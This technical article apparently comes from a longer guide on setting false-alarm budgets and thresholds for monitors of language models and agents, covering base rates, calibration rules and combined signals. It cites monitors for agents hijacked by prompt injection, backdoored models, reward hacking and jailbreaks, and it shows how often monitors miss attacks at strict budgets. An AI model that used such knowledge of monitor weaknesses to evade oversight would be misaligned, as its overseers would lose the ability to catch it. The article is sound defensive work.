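Before choosing a threshold, the operator has to decide the highest false-positive rate (FPR) they will accept. Researchers often aim for 5% or 10%; Tehabsim and colleagues aimed for 5% with MTK. A shared figure makes detectors easier to compare, but it is a poor default for a live service. Whether 5% is acceptable there depends on how rare bad requests are and how many alarms people can check.

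### From the base rate to precision

If a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are bad, the base rate is 0.01%. A detector with a detection rate (TPR) of 60% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% would catch 60 of the bad requests and flag about 50,000 of the 999,900 benign ones, so roughly one alarm in 830 would be correct.

Bayes' rule gives the general calculation. If $\pi$ is the base rate,

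$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

The top line is the share of all requests that are bad and raise an alarm. The bottom line is the share that raise an alarm for any reason. Here the result is 0.00006 / (0.00006 + 0.049995), or 0.12%. A better TPR would hardly help, since catching all 100 bad requests would raise precision only to 0.2%. The operator has to lower the FPR, and rearranging the formula shows by how much:

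$$\text{FPR} = \text{TPR}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

Suppose the operator wants half of all alarms to be correct and expects the TPR to fall to 50% at the stricter threshold. The FPR must then be 0.5 × 100/999,900, or about 0.005%, which is one thousandth of 5%. This gives 50 correct alarms and 50 false ones a day.

A 5% FPR can still be reasonable when the problem being detected is common. If one answer in five were wrong, 75% of the alarms from a detector with the same 60% TPR and 5% FPR would be correct.

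For a given base rate, precision depends only on the ratio of TPR to FPR, so a detector that catches nearly everything can still be useless. *HALLMARK* (2026) benchmarks tools that look for made-up citations. At a base rate of 2%, the most aggressive tools caught at least 87% of the made-up citations, but fewer than one in 35 of their flags was correct. The best independent tool reached a precision of about 16%.

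### What reviewers can handle

A service can accept a precision below 50% if its reviewers can check all the alarms. Five reviewers who each check 100 alarms a day can handle 500. If the detector catches 50 of the day's 100 anomalous inputs (a TPR of 50%), the reviewers can also check 450 false alarms. With about a million normal inputs a day, that allows a false positive rate of 0.045%, and precision is 10%. A false positive rate of 5% would require about 500 reviewers.

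People may also stop taking alarms seriously well before they run out of time to check them. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, examined this problem in software that detects break-ins on computer networks. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare real events are. Axelsson imagined a small network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught both would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and Axelsson wrote that by then "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

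Axelsson had no experiments on security staff to draw on, but studies of people running power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. Reviewers whose whole job is checking alarms might be more patient than a system administrator with other duties, but staying attentive at a precision of 10% is still a lot to ask of anyone.

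The article also compared published detectors with the required FPR. All the anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual, had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some systems that look for known attack patterns came close to the requirement. The anomaly results all came from one 1993 study, so they are weak evidence about detectors that read a language model's activations. But the same calculation applies to label-free detectors, which also flag what is unusual rather than what is harmful.

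A higher false-alarm rate is acceptable if a model reviews the alarms first. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tests fast models that screen web requests for attacks and pass suspicious ones to a second tier, with thresholds set to escalate 5% of benign traffic. Screening ten million requests a day with the cheaper of two models would cost about $93,000 a year. At that volume, the 5% rate would send nearly half a million benign requests a day to the second tier. Another model could plausibly review that many, but a human team could not.

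### What counts as one alarm

An FPR means little without its alarm unit. Suppose a monitor scores every step of an agent's task, and each benign step has a 5% chance of raising an alarm. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a ten-step task is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{10} = 40.1\%$$

For twenty steps it is 64.2%.

Steps in the same task are unlikely to be independent, because they share much of their text. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives bounds that hold for any kind of dependence. If each of $n$ steps has false-positive rate $p$, the rate for the whole task satisfies

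$$p \;\le\; \text{FPR}_{\text{task}} \;\le\; \min(1,\,np)$$

If a task has ten steps, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance that a harmless task raises at least one alarm is between 5% and 50%. It is 5% if the same few tasks raise an alarm at every step, and 50% if no task raises more than one. An odd but harmless task probably looks odd at several steps, so the rate is probably between 5% and 40%. Knowing the rate per step more precisely does not narrow this range.

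An operator who wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per ten-step task could allow 0.5% per step. This keeps the task rate within 5% even if alarms at different steps are correlated, but if alarms cluster, it is stricter than necessary and lets more bad tasks through. It is usually better to score each task by its most suspicious step and set the threshold on that score to meet the 5% limit. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a similar rule for step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. They count an alarm at any step as an alarm on the whole output and control the false-alarm rate for whole outputs.

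The unit can also change how much the monitor catches. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* includes a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that plant text in a tool's output to redirect an agent. With one attempt per case and a 5% false-alarm budget, a monitor without access to activations caught 5 of 14 hijacked cases. With ten attempts per case, it caught 2 of 38. With ten attempts, a benign case has ten chances to score high, which raises the threshold. The counts are small and the two sets of cases differ, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

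The same daily limit on false alarms also gives a different rate depending on the unit. Fifty false alarms a day are 0.005% of a million steps. If those steps make up 100,000 ten-step tasks and each false alarm falls in a different task, then 0.05% of tasks have a false alarm.

### From AUROC to detection at a strict budget

Many papers give only an AUROC, which does not directly show how much a detector catches at 5%, let alone at 0.005%. A rough conversion assumes that benign and bad scores both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, and that the bad curve's mean is $d$ standard deviations higher. Then

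$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad \text{TPR} = \Phi(d - z)$$

$\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, and $z$ is how many standard deviations the threshold is above the benign mean. $z$ is 1.64 for a 5% budget and 2.33 for a 1% budget. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to $d$ = 1.81, so the TPR is $\Phi(0.17)$, or 57%, at the 5% budget and $\Phi(-0.51)$, or 30%, at the 1% budget.

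| AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | At 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 18% | 6% | 0.9% | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 32% | 13% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% | 6% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% | 27% |

In the million-request service, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 would catch about two of the 100 bad requests at the 0.005% false-alarm rate. Catching 50 would take an AUROC of about 0.997.

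Real scores often depart from these assumptions, starting with the equal spreads. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, give the version for unequal ones:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right), \qquad \text{TPR} = \Phi(\mu - \sigma z)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the benign standard deviation divided by the bad one, and $\mu$ is the difference between the means divided by the bad standard deviation. When they fitted this model to four datasets from medicine and weather forecasting, $\sigma$ ranged from 0.65 to 1.22. Varying $\sigma$ over that range changes the TPR greatly at strict budgets. With the AUROC held at 0.90, the TPR at a 1% budget is 51% for $\sigma$ = 0.65 and 21% for $\sigma$ = 1.22. At a 0.005% budget, the TPRs are 16% and 0.3%, respectively.

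The curves may not be bell-shaped either. A goodness-of-fit test rejected the model for both of Gneiting and Vogel's larger datasets, which had 3,450 and 5,449 cases. Language-model traffic seems at least as likely to depart from it. Benign requests come in many kinds, and one unusual kind, such as requests in a rare language, can account for the highest benign scores. Attack scores can also cluster, as those of the SAA prompts did just below MTK's threshold.

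The equal-spread formula can predict a TPR that is too low or too high. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, an activation monitor that predicted whether a model would refuse a request had an AUROC of 0.934. It caught 72% of refusals at a measured FPR of 1.8%, where the formula predicts 52%. On AgentDojo, another activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 hijacked cases at a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm budget. Part of that gap arises because the AUROC was calculated over single attempts, while the detection figure counted cases of ten attempts. The formula therefore gives only a first estimate, and the operator still has to measure the TPR at the false-alarm budget they intend to use.

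### A test on hijacked agents

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measures how far precision falls when attacks become rare. The paper first audits eleven earlier evaluations. In test sets that contained both classes, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

They then tested their own detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions. These detectors used tool traces, which record the tools an agent called and what they returned, rather than activations. One was a logistic regression on features such as how often the agent called each tool, the total number of calls, and the length of the tools' replies. It had an AUROC of 0.879, and at the chosen threshold it caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of benign sessions.

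The test set had 831 attacked sessions and 825 benign ones, so about 80% of the alarms on it were correct. If 2% of sessions were attacked, the same true and false positive rates would make 7.6% of alarms correct, or 12.2 false alarms for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, only 0.4% would be correct. Abbasi and colleagues set the threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, without a false-alarm budget. A stricter threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more attacks.

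Precision also depended on which benign sessions were in the test. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", benign sessions that are easy to mistake for attacks. At the 2% attack rate, precision was 0.117 when all the benign sessions were ordinary and 0.039 when all were hard negatives. The precision of 0.076 comes from a mix in which 27% of the benign sessions were hard negatives. An FPR budget therefore needs a description of the benign traffic it applies to. Kramár and colleagues measure the FPR of their Gemini probes separately on random traffic, on hard negatives and on prompts that tend to set off false alarms.

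AlignmentCheck, a more sophisticated monitor that asks a language model whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request, did not reliably solve the problem. At a 2% attack rate, its precision on recorded AgentDojo runs would be 0.096 with Llama 3.3 and 0.32 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.59) with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDrift, its precision with Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be only 0.054.

The calculation uses only the base rate, the TPR and the FPR, so an activation monitor with the same rates would have the same precision. But none of this measures how well activations separate attacks from ordinary work.

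### When nobody knows the base rate

Published base rates vary widely depending on what counts as bad. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes that about 8% of real user queries are malicious. At that rate, a detector that catches 90% of bad queries and flags 10% of benign ones is right in 44% of its alarms. At the base rate in the million-request service, the same detector would be right in 0.09% of its alarms. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that malicious queries are only a stand-in for misbehaviour by the model itself, which may be much rarer.

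An operator can estimate the base rate of bad requests by checking a random sample of traffic, but the sample must be large if bad requests are rare. If 100 requests in a million are bad, a sample of 10,000 contains one on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. Finding none in 10,000 is compatible with a base rate of up to about 0.03%.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, using a language model to label misbehaviour. To forecast how often a new model would misbehave, they had it answer prompts from conversations with an earlier model. They tested this method on models that OpenAI had already released, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate measured in use. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a kind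 of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how training rewards it. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and measured 35.2. A monitor with a 50% TPR and a 0.005% FPR would have a precision of about 15% at the predicted rate and 78% at the measured rate. Rates also changed over time, and often varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which discusses defences against scams, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. For a million requests a day and a TPR of 50%, the range might look like this:

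| Bad requests a day | Precision at 5% FPR | At 0.045% | At 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 1% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 53% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 92% | 99% |

The operator can look for a budget that is tolerable across the whole plausible range. In the bottom row, even a 0.005% budget would leave the service with about 5,000 correct alarms a day, ten times what five reviewers can check. Real detectors would also catch less at the stricter budgets, so the table's right-hand columns overstate how well those budgets would work.

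A request is worth reviewing when the chance that it is bad, multiplied by the cost of missing it, exceeds the cost of the review. If a review costs $5 and a miss costs $5,000, the break-even chance is 0.1%. This break-even chance applies to the least suspicious request that still raises an alarm, so precision across all alarms will be higher.

To turn that rule into a budget, the operator needs the ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the threshold changes. Gneiting and Vogel show that the curve's slope at any threshold equals the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common that score is among bad cases than among benign ones. If $c$ is the cost of a review and $m$ the cost of a miss, the break-even slope is

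$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{c}{m-c}$$

With a base rate of 0.01%, the target slope is about 10. For a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 and equal-variance normal score distributions, the ROC curve reaches that slope at an FPR of about 1.5% and a TPR of 36%. Each day, the service would review about 14,700 false alarms, which would cost roughly $74,000 and prevent $180,000 of harm. Five reviewers could handle only 500 alarms a day and would catch about seven bad requests instead of 36, so the calculation also supports hiring more reviewers.

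The best FPR is very sensitive to the inputs. It drops to about 0.03% if a miss costs $500 instead of $5,000, and rises to 18% if the base rate is 0.1% instead of 0.01%. The operator should therefore repeat the calculation at both ends of each plausible range. Measured costs are also scarce. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes a similar trade-off between benefits and costs, but its experiments did not measure the cost of reviewing an alarm or blocking an action.

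The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* points out that more false alarms may be justified when the response is to call a customer back before a large transfer than when it is to block routine calls. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) likewise looks for a policy between acting on every signal, which is expensive when intruders are rare, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector pointless.

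The operator can also raise the base rate by monitoring only the riskiest requests. Suppose that a tenth of the million requests let an agent spend money or change files, and that these include 80 of the 100 bad ones. The base rate among them is 0.08%, so the FPR that makes half of all alarms correct at a 50% TPR rises from 0.005% to 0.04%. However, this leaves the other 20 bad requests unmonitored. The threshold for the higher FPR is also easier to calibrate. An FPR of 0.005% allows only one false alarm in 20,000 benign requests, so the operator cannot locate its threshold with a calibration set of a few hundred.

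## Calculating the threshold from calibration data

Once the operator has a signal and a false-alarm budget, they must choose the score that triggers the alarm. The ideal threshold depends on the distribution of all future benign scores, but the operator has only a sample, in which the very high scores that determine the threshold are the rarest. Some rules handle this by assuming a shape for the distribution, while others use only the order of the scores.

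### A formula from an assumed distribution

An operator can set a threshold for the Mahalanobis distance without any calibration scores if benign activations follow a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions with known mean and covariance. The squared distance of a benign case then follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. In two dimensions, 1% of benign cases have a squared distance above 9.21, so the threshold for a 1% budget is a distance of 3.03. In the earlier example, the point (1, −1), at distance 4.47, would raise an alarm, and (1, 1), at distance 1.03, would not.

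The formula works for any false-alarm budget, however strict. For a budget of 0.005%, it gives a threshold of 4.45 without requiring a large benign sample. But the threshold is only as accurate as the assumption behind it, and small errors matter far more in high dimensions. On a layer with 4,096 activations, the average squared distance is 4,096 and the 1% threshold is about 4,310. In ordinary distance, the threshold is 65.6, less than 3% above the typical 64.

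Even if the activations were normally distributed, errors in the estimated covariance would remove much of this margin. With 206,000 benign examples, the size of Chen and colleagues' safe set, new benign cases would have squared distances about 2% larger than the formula assumes, and the 1% threshold would give an FPR of about 8%. Real activations are also unlikely to be exactly normal. If their overall size varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 2%, the FPR would be about 13%, even with a perfect estimate of the covariance. Keeping the distance as a score and setting its threshold from calibration data is safer.

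### The most extreme benign value

An operator can instead flag anything more extreme than all the benign cases so far. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses this rule to detect behaviour a model acquired during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing base model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's in two matrices per layer. It then uses singular value decomposition to split each difference into directions, ordered by how much of the change they account for, and keeps the top 20 from each. For a 32-layer model, that makes 1,280 directions.

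For every token, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. The monitor records the lowest and highest values for each direction on benign traffic. It raises an alarm on a later prompt if any token's similarity to any direction falls outside the range recorded for that direction, with a small tolerance for numerical error.

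The guarantee comes from a symmetry. If the monitor has processed $n-1$ benign prompts, the next benign one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n$, so it has a chance of $1/n$ of setting a new high and $1/n$ of setting a new low. With $t$ directions,

$$\text{FPR} \lesssim \frac{2t}{n}$$

For 1,280 directions, lowering this bound to 1% takes 256,000 prompts. The actual rate can be much lower, because one odd prompt is often extreme in many directions at once.

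Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on 13 models with backdoors. The false positive rate (FPR) was at most 1.2% on the chats used to set the ranges and at most 0.39% on exam questions. The monitor flagged at least 99% of triggered responses in ten of the models, and 44%, 67% and 75% in the other three. On three models that developers had trained to forget certain topics, it flagged 36% to 95% of responses about those topics, with an FPR of at most 1.8%.

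The rule's main weakness is that one strange prompt can permanently widen the range. In the model with 67% detection, the trigger included the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which Zhong and Raghunathan think were too common in the calibration chats. The monitor also widens the range after each alarm, so it may miss the same trigger the second time.

The rule also doesn't let the operator choose an FPR budget. The FPR falls as traffic accumulates, and the detection rate can fall with it. On one of the models with forgotten topics, Zhong and Raghunathan made the monitor more sensitive by dropping the top and bottom 0.1% of calibration values along each direction. This narrowed each range only slightly, but the FPR rose from 0.94% to 8.54% because a prompt is flagged if it falls outside any one range.

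### The plain quantile

With a single score, the operator can meet a false-alarm budget by setting the threshold so that the budgeted share of benign calibration scores exceeds it. For 1,000 benign scores and a 1% budget, the threshold is the 11th-highest score, which leaves 10 above it. This rule needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

The weakness is sampling error, since another 1,000 benign cases would give a different 11th-highest score. If an operator repeated the calibration many times with fresh data, the true FPR would fall between about 0.6% and 1.7% in 90% of the repeats and exceed the 1% budget in 58% of them.

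### A certified threshold

To limit that risk, the operator can set the threshold so that fewer calibration scores exceed it, using the binomial distribution to calculate how many fewer. Let $\alpha$ be the budget, and let $t^*$ be the ideal threshold, which exactly a share $\alpha$ of all benign cases exceeds. The operator doesn't know $t^*$, but each independent calibration score exceeds it with probability $\alpha$, so the number of scores above $t^*$ in a sample of $m$ follows a binomial distribution.

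Now suppose the operator picks a threshold that leaves $k$ calibration scores above it. This threshold is too low only if it lies below $t^*$, which requires that at most $k$ of the calibration scores exceed $t^*$. The chance of going over budget is therefore at most

$$\Pr(\text{FPR} > \alpha) \le \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{m-j}$$

For 95% confidence, the operator picks the largest $k$ for which this sum is no more than 5%. With 1,000 scores and a 1% budget, the sum is 2.9% for $k=4$ and 6.6% for $k=5$, so only 4 scores can lie above the threshold, compared with 10 for the plain quantile. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* expresses the same rule using the beta distribution and traces it to earlier work in statistics.

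The extra confidence reduces detection. The certified threshold has an average FPR of 0.5%, half the 1% limit. For a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 whose benign and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal spread, this lowers the TPR from about 30% to 22%. More data recovers most of the loss: with 10,000 benign scores, 83 can lie above the threshold instead of 100, and the TPR is about 28%.

Below a certain sample size, no threshold qualifies. The most cautious choice is the highest calibration score, where $k=0$ and the sum reduces to $(1-\alpha)^m$. For 95% confidence this must be no more than 0.05, so

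$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

| False-alarm budget | Minimum independent benign units |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.045% | 6,656 |
| 0.005% | 59,914 |

The last two rows are the budgets from the million-request service, where 0.045% matched the capacity of five reviewers and 0.005% made half of all alarms correct. With the minimum number of calibration examples, the average FPR is only about a third of the budget, so it is worth collecting several times that number.

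The guarantee requires calibration units that are independent of each other and come from the same distribution as future benign traffic. So if the alarm unit is an agent's whole task, a task with twenty steps counts as one unit, with its highest score. The detector also has to be final before it scores the calibration set. The guarantee covers only one threshold, so an operator who wanted a different threshold for each cluster of requests would need enough benign units in every cluster.

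Tied scores don't invalidate the guarantee as long as an alarm requires a score strictly above the threshold, but they can make the monitor useless. In the earlier example where 12% of benign questions had the highest possible semantic entropy, a 5% budget and a large calibration set would almost certainly put the certified threshold at that maximum, so the monitor would never raise an alarm.

### A looser guarantee

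The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality also works for any distribution. If $F(s)$ is the share of all benign scores at or below $s$, and $\hat F(s)$ is the same share in a calibration set of $m$ scores, then

$$\Pr\left(\max_s |\hat F(s) - F(s)| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

With 1,000 scores and 95% confidence, the margin $\varepsilon$ is 4.3 percentage points. Even if no calibration score exceeds the threshold, the inequality guarantees only that the FPR is at most 4.3%. Guaranteeing an FPR of at most 1% takes 18,445 scores with the inequality and 299 with the binomial calculation. For a budget of 0.005%, the numbers are about 738 million and 60,000.

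The inequality is so loose because it applies the same margin to every possible threshold. The margin has to be wide enough for the middle of the distribution, where sampling error is largest, even though an alarm threshold sits far out in the tail. But the operator can look at the results before picking a threshold and still have a valid guarantee.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value expresses a new score as a rank among the calibration scores:

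$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as high}}{1 + m}$$

If 7 of 1,000 benign scores are at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 8/1,001, or 0.8%, so a monitor with a 1% budget raises an alarm. With this budget, 9 of the calibration scores are above the threshold.

The method requires only exchangeability, a weaker condition than independence. Exchangeability means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new benign case is equally likely. The new case is therefore equally likely to take any rank, so its chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

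But that is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. An operator who calibrates once and runs the monitor for months gets a single FPR, which could be well over budget. The table compares the rules for 1,000 independent benign scores and a 1% budget.

| Rule | Scores left above the threshold | Average FPR | Chance that the FPR exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest benign score | 0 | 0.1% | Below 0.01% |
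| Certified at 95% | 4 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Conformal p-value | 9 | 1.0% | 46% |
| Plain quantile | 10 | 1.1% | 58% |

Whether a conformal method limits false alarms or misses depends on which cases are in the calibration set. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) calibrated on hallucinated answers, which limits misses. Its scores came from comparing the text of an answer with its source documents, not from activations. On HaluEval, a collection of realistic ChatGPT errors, the detector caught 94.5% of hallucinations, close to its 95% target, but it was useless because it also flagged every correct answer. On artificial errors, made by swapping answers between questions, the same method caught 95.8% with no false alarms.

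### Calibration traffic that contains bad cases

All these rules assume that the calibration cases are benign, but unchecked ordinary traffic will include some bad ones. Bad cases tend to score high, so they take up places above the threshold that benign cases should have filled, which makes the threshold too high.

Suppose an operator has 10,000 unchecked requests and a false positive rate (FPR) budget of 1%, and sets the threshold so that 100 requests exceed it. Suppose also that the detector is perfect, so every bad request scores higher than every benign one. If 0.5% of the requests are bad, all 50 bad requests exceed the threshold along with 50 benign ones, and the FPR is 0.5% instead of 1%. If 2% are bad, all 100 requests above the threshold are bad. The FPR is then zero, but the other 100 bad requests fall below the threshold.

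The table compares this with a weaker detector that has an AUROC of 0.90 and equal-spread bell curves.

| Share of bad cases | Perfect detector: FPR | Perfect detector: TPR | AUROC 0.90: FPR | AUROC 0.90: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 100% | 1% | 30% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.86% | 28% |
| 2% | 0% | 50% | 0.55% | 23% |

Contamination harms the better detector more, because that detector gives top scores to more of the bad cases. But contamination can barely increase false alarms. If a share $c$ of the traffic is bad and a share $\alpha$ exceeds the threshold, then apart from sampling error the FPR is at most $\alpha/(1-c)$, which is 1.02% here for $c$ = 2%. The FPR reaches this limit only if every bad case scores below the threshold.

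The effect of contamination depends on its size relative to the budget. In the service with 100 bad requests in a million, the base rate of 0.01% is negligible next to a 1% budget but twice as large as a 0.005% budget. With the smaller budget, only 50 requests in a million can exceed the threshold, so even a perfect detector would flag 50 of the bad requests and miss the other 50.

Correcting for contamination only requires checking the highest-scoring requests, because only they affect the threshold. The operator can read requests from the highest score down and stop after finding the planned number of benign ones. In the example with 2% contamination, the operator would read at most about 300 of the 10,000 requests. This reintroduces a small amount of labelling.

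### The calibrated entropy score

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, test a score that they can build with or without labels. They call it the calibrated entropy score. It compares the next-token entropies in an answer with a reference distribution $F$ of token entropies from earlier answers:

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F(\text{mean entropy}) \times F(\text{highest entropy})}$$

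If the answer's mean entropy exceeds that of 60% of the reference tokens and its maximum entropy exceeds that of 95% of them, the score is √(0.60 × 0.95), or about 0.75. Including the maximum lets one very uncertain token raise the score of a long answer that is otherwise confident. Computing the score takes one pass through the model and uses only its next-token probabilities.

The labelled version's reference contains only answers that a judge model marked as free of hallucinations, while the unlabelled version's contains every answer. Villani and colleagues compared the two on ten models and eight question-answering datasets, with 500 answers for each combination. Typically 27% of answers were hallucinated. The median AUROC was 0.653 both with and without labels. It was still 0.653 when half of the labelled reference was replaced with tokens from hallucinated answers.

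The results are this stable because the reference only rescales the entropies and never reverses their order. Token entropies also have similar distributions in good and hallucinated answers, so mixing the two kinds of answer barely changes the rescaling. Ranking by plain length-normalised entropy lowers the median AUROC by only about 0.007. Villani and colleagues computed each AUROC on the same 500 answers that supplied the reference, which makes the result less convincing, though a reference with so little influence leaves little room for overfitting.

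These figures are not alarm rates, and contamination affects a threshold much more than a ranking. Suppose an operator sets a threshold that flags 5% of a set of unchecked answers, 27% of which are hallucinated. If the scores of hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers follow normal distributions with equal variance, and the AUROC is 0.653, the false positive rate would be about 3.2% instead of 5%, and the true positive rate about 10% instead of 14%. The AUROC would not change.

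Villani and colleagues prove a guarantee for contaminated references. If contamination moves the true distribution by at most $\gamma$ and sampling error adds at most $\varepsilon$, the estimated reference is within $\gamma + \varepsilon$ of the clean one at every point. This bound is correct but too loose for setting a strict threshold. With $\gamma$ at 2%, a threshold with an apparent FPR of 1% could have a true FPR of up to 3% before sampling error, whereas the direct argument above limits it to 1.02%.

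They control $\varepsilon$ with a version of the DKW inequality that handles answers of different lengths. The inequality applies to the reference distribution, not to the alarm. Under their general bound, an error of 0.01 in the reference can change the score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by up to 0.14.

They also prove a bound on the FPR that shrinks as answers get longer:

$$\text{FPR} \le \exp\left(\frac{-2m(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{(\log V)^2}\right)$$

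Here $m$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $V$ is the vocabulary size, $\mu_0$ is the average token entropy in good answers, and $\mu$ is a higher value that sets the threshold. For Llama-3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a gap of 1 between $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ (in natural-log units), the bound is below one in a million for 1,000 tokens but 87% for ten. The answers in these experiments had a median length of 4 to 15 tokens, depending on the dataset.

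Like the chi-squared formula, the bound relies on an assumption about the data, namely that token entropies are independent. Villani and colleagues found a median correlation of only 0.06 between neighbouring tokens' entropies, but in 16% of answers the correlation was stronger than 0.3. When they built artificial answers by drawing tokens independently, error rates fell below 0.1% at 1,000 tokens, as predicted, but this experiment does not test the assumption on real text.

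### Alarms from several signals

If a monitor raises an alarm whenever any of several signals crosses its threshold, the false alarms add up as they do over the steps of a task. The total false alarm rate is at most the sum of the separate rates (the union bound), so three signals at 5% each give at most 15%. If the signals are independent, the total is 14.3%. The Bonferroni correction divides the false alarm budget by the number of signals, so three signals that share a 5% budget get 1.67% each. This keeps the total within budget however much the signals' false alarms overlap.

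Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, measured how much the false alarms from three signals overlap. Diffusion language models start with a fully masked response and fill in the words over many steps. One signal compares the probabilities of refusal words and compliance words before the first step, and the other two track how the model's predictions change during the early steps. With each signal set to flag 5% of 450 benign prompts, the three together flagged about 14%, so few prompts were flagged by more than one signal.

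After a Bonferroni correction, the combined false positive rate was 5.1% for a 5% budget and 9.1% to 9.3% for a 10% budget. The slight overshoot at 5% is probably due to rounding. Each of the three signals is allotted 1.67% of the 450 prompts, or 7.5 prompts, and if each flags eight, the total can reach 24 prompts, or 5.3%. These rates appear to come from the same benign prompts that set the thresholds, so they measure how much the signals' false positives overlap, not how the thresholds perform on new traffic.

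Splitting the budget wastes part of it when some signals don't respond to an attack. One jailbreak method, DIJA, fills the response template with fragments of harmful text. On the model LLaDA-MoE, one signal ranked DIJA prompts above benign ones with an AUROC of 0.85, but the combined alarm caught only 10% of them at a 10% budget. The other two signals took two-thirds of the budget, even though they tended to score DIJA prompts lower than benign ones.

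An operator can also merge the signals into one score and set a single threshold on it, instead of giving each signal its own. Bach and colleagues convert each signal to a number of standard deviations from its benign mean and use the largest as the score. This method uses the full 10% budget. It caught slightly more attacks in three of four comparisons, for example 12.3% instead of 9.8%, and tied in the fourth. The gain is small because there was little overlap to recover, but merging also lets the certified rule apply directly to the single score.

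Another approach gives credit for agreement between signals. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, compute a conformal p-value for each of $K$ scores and sort them from smallest to largest. They raise an alarm if, for any $j$, the $j$-th smallest satisfies

$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{\alpha}{(1+\varepsilon)\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1K\right)}\times\frac{j}{K}$$

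The sum in the denominator keeps the rule valid when the scores depend on each other, and $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the limited size of the calibration set. With four scores, a 10% budget and $\varepsilon$ close to zero, the limits are 1.2%, 2.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. Four p-values of 3%, 4%, 4.5% and 4.7% would raise an alarm because all four are below 4.8%. They wouldn't under Bonferroni, where at least one would have to be below 2.5%. But if only one score is unusual, its p-value has to be below 1.2% to raise an alarm, compared with 2.5% under Bonferroni.

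Li and colleagues combined four scores that measure how much 20 sampled answers to a question disagree, and tested the combination on four models and two datasets. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it caught 57% to 71% of the questions likely to produce hallucinations on CoQA and 82% to 91% on TriviaQA. The combination beat every individual score in only three of the eight tests, but the individual scores were much less reliable. For example, the score based on overlap in wording was the best of all on CoQA for two models but the worst on TriviaQA for all four, where it caught 30% to 57%.

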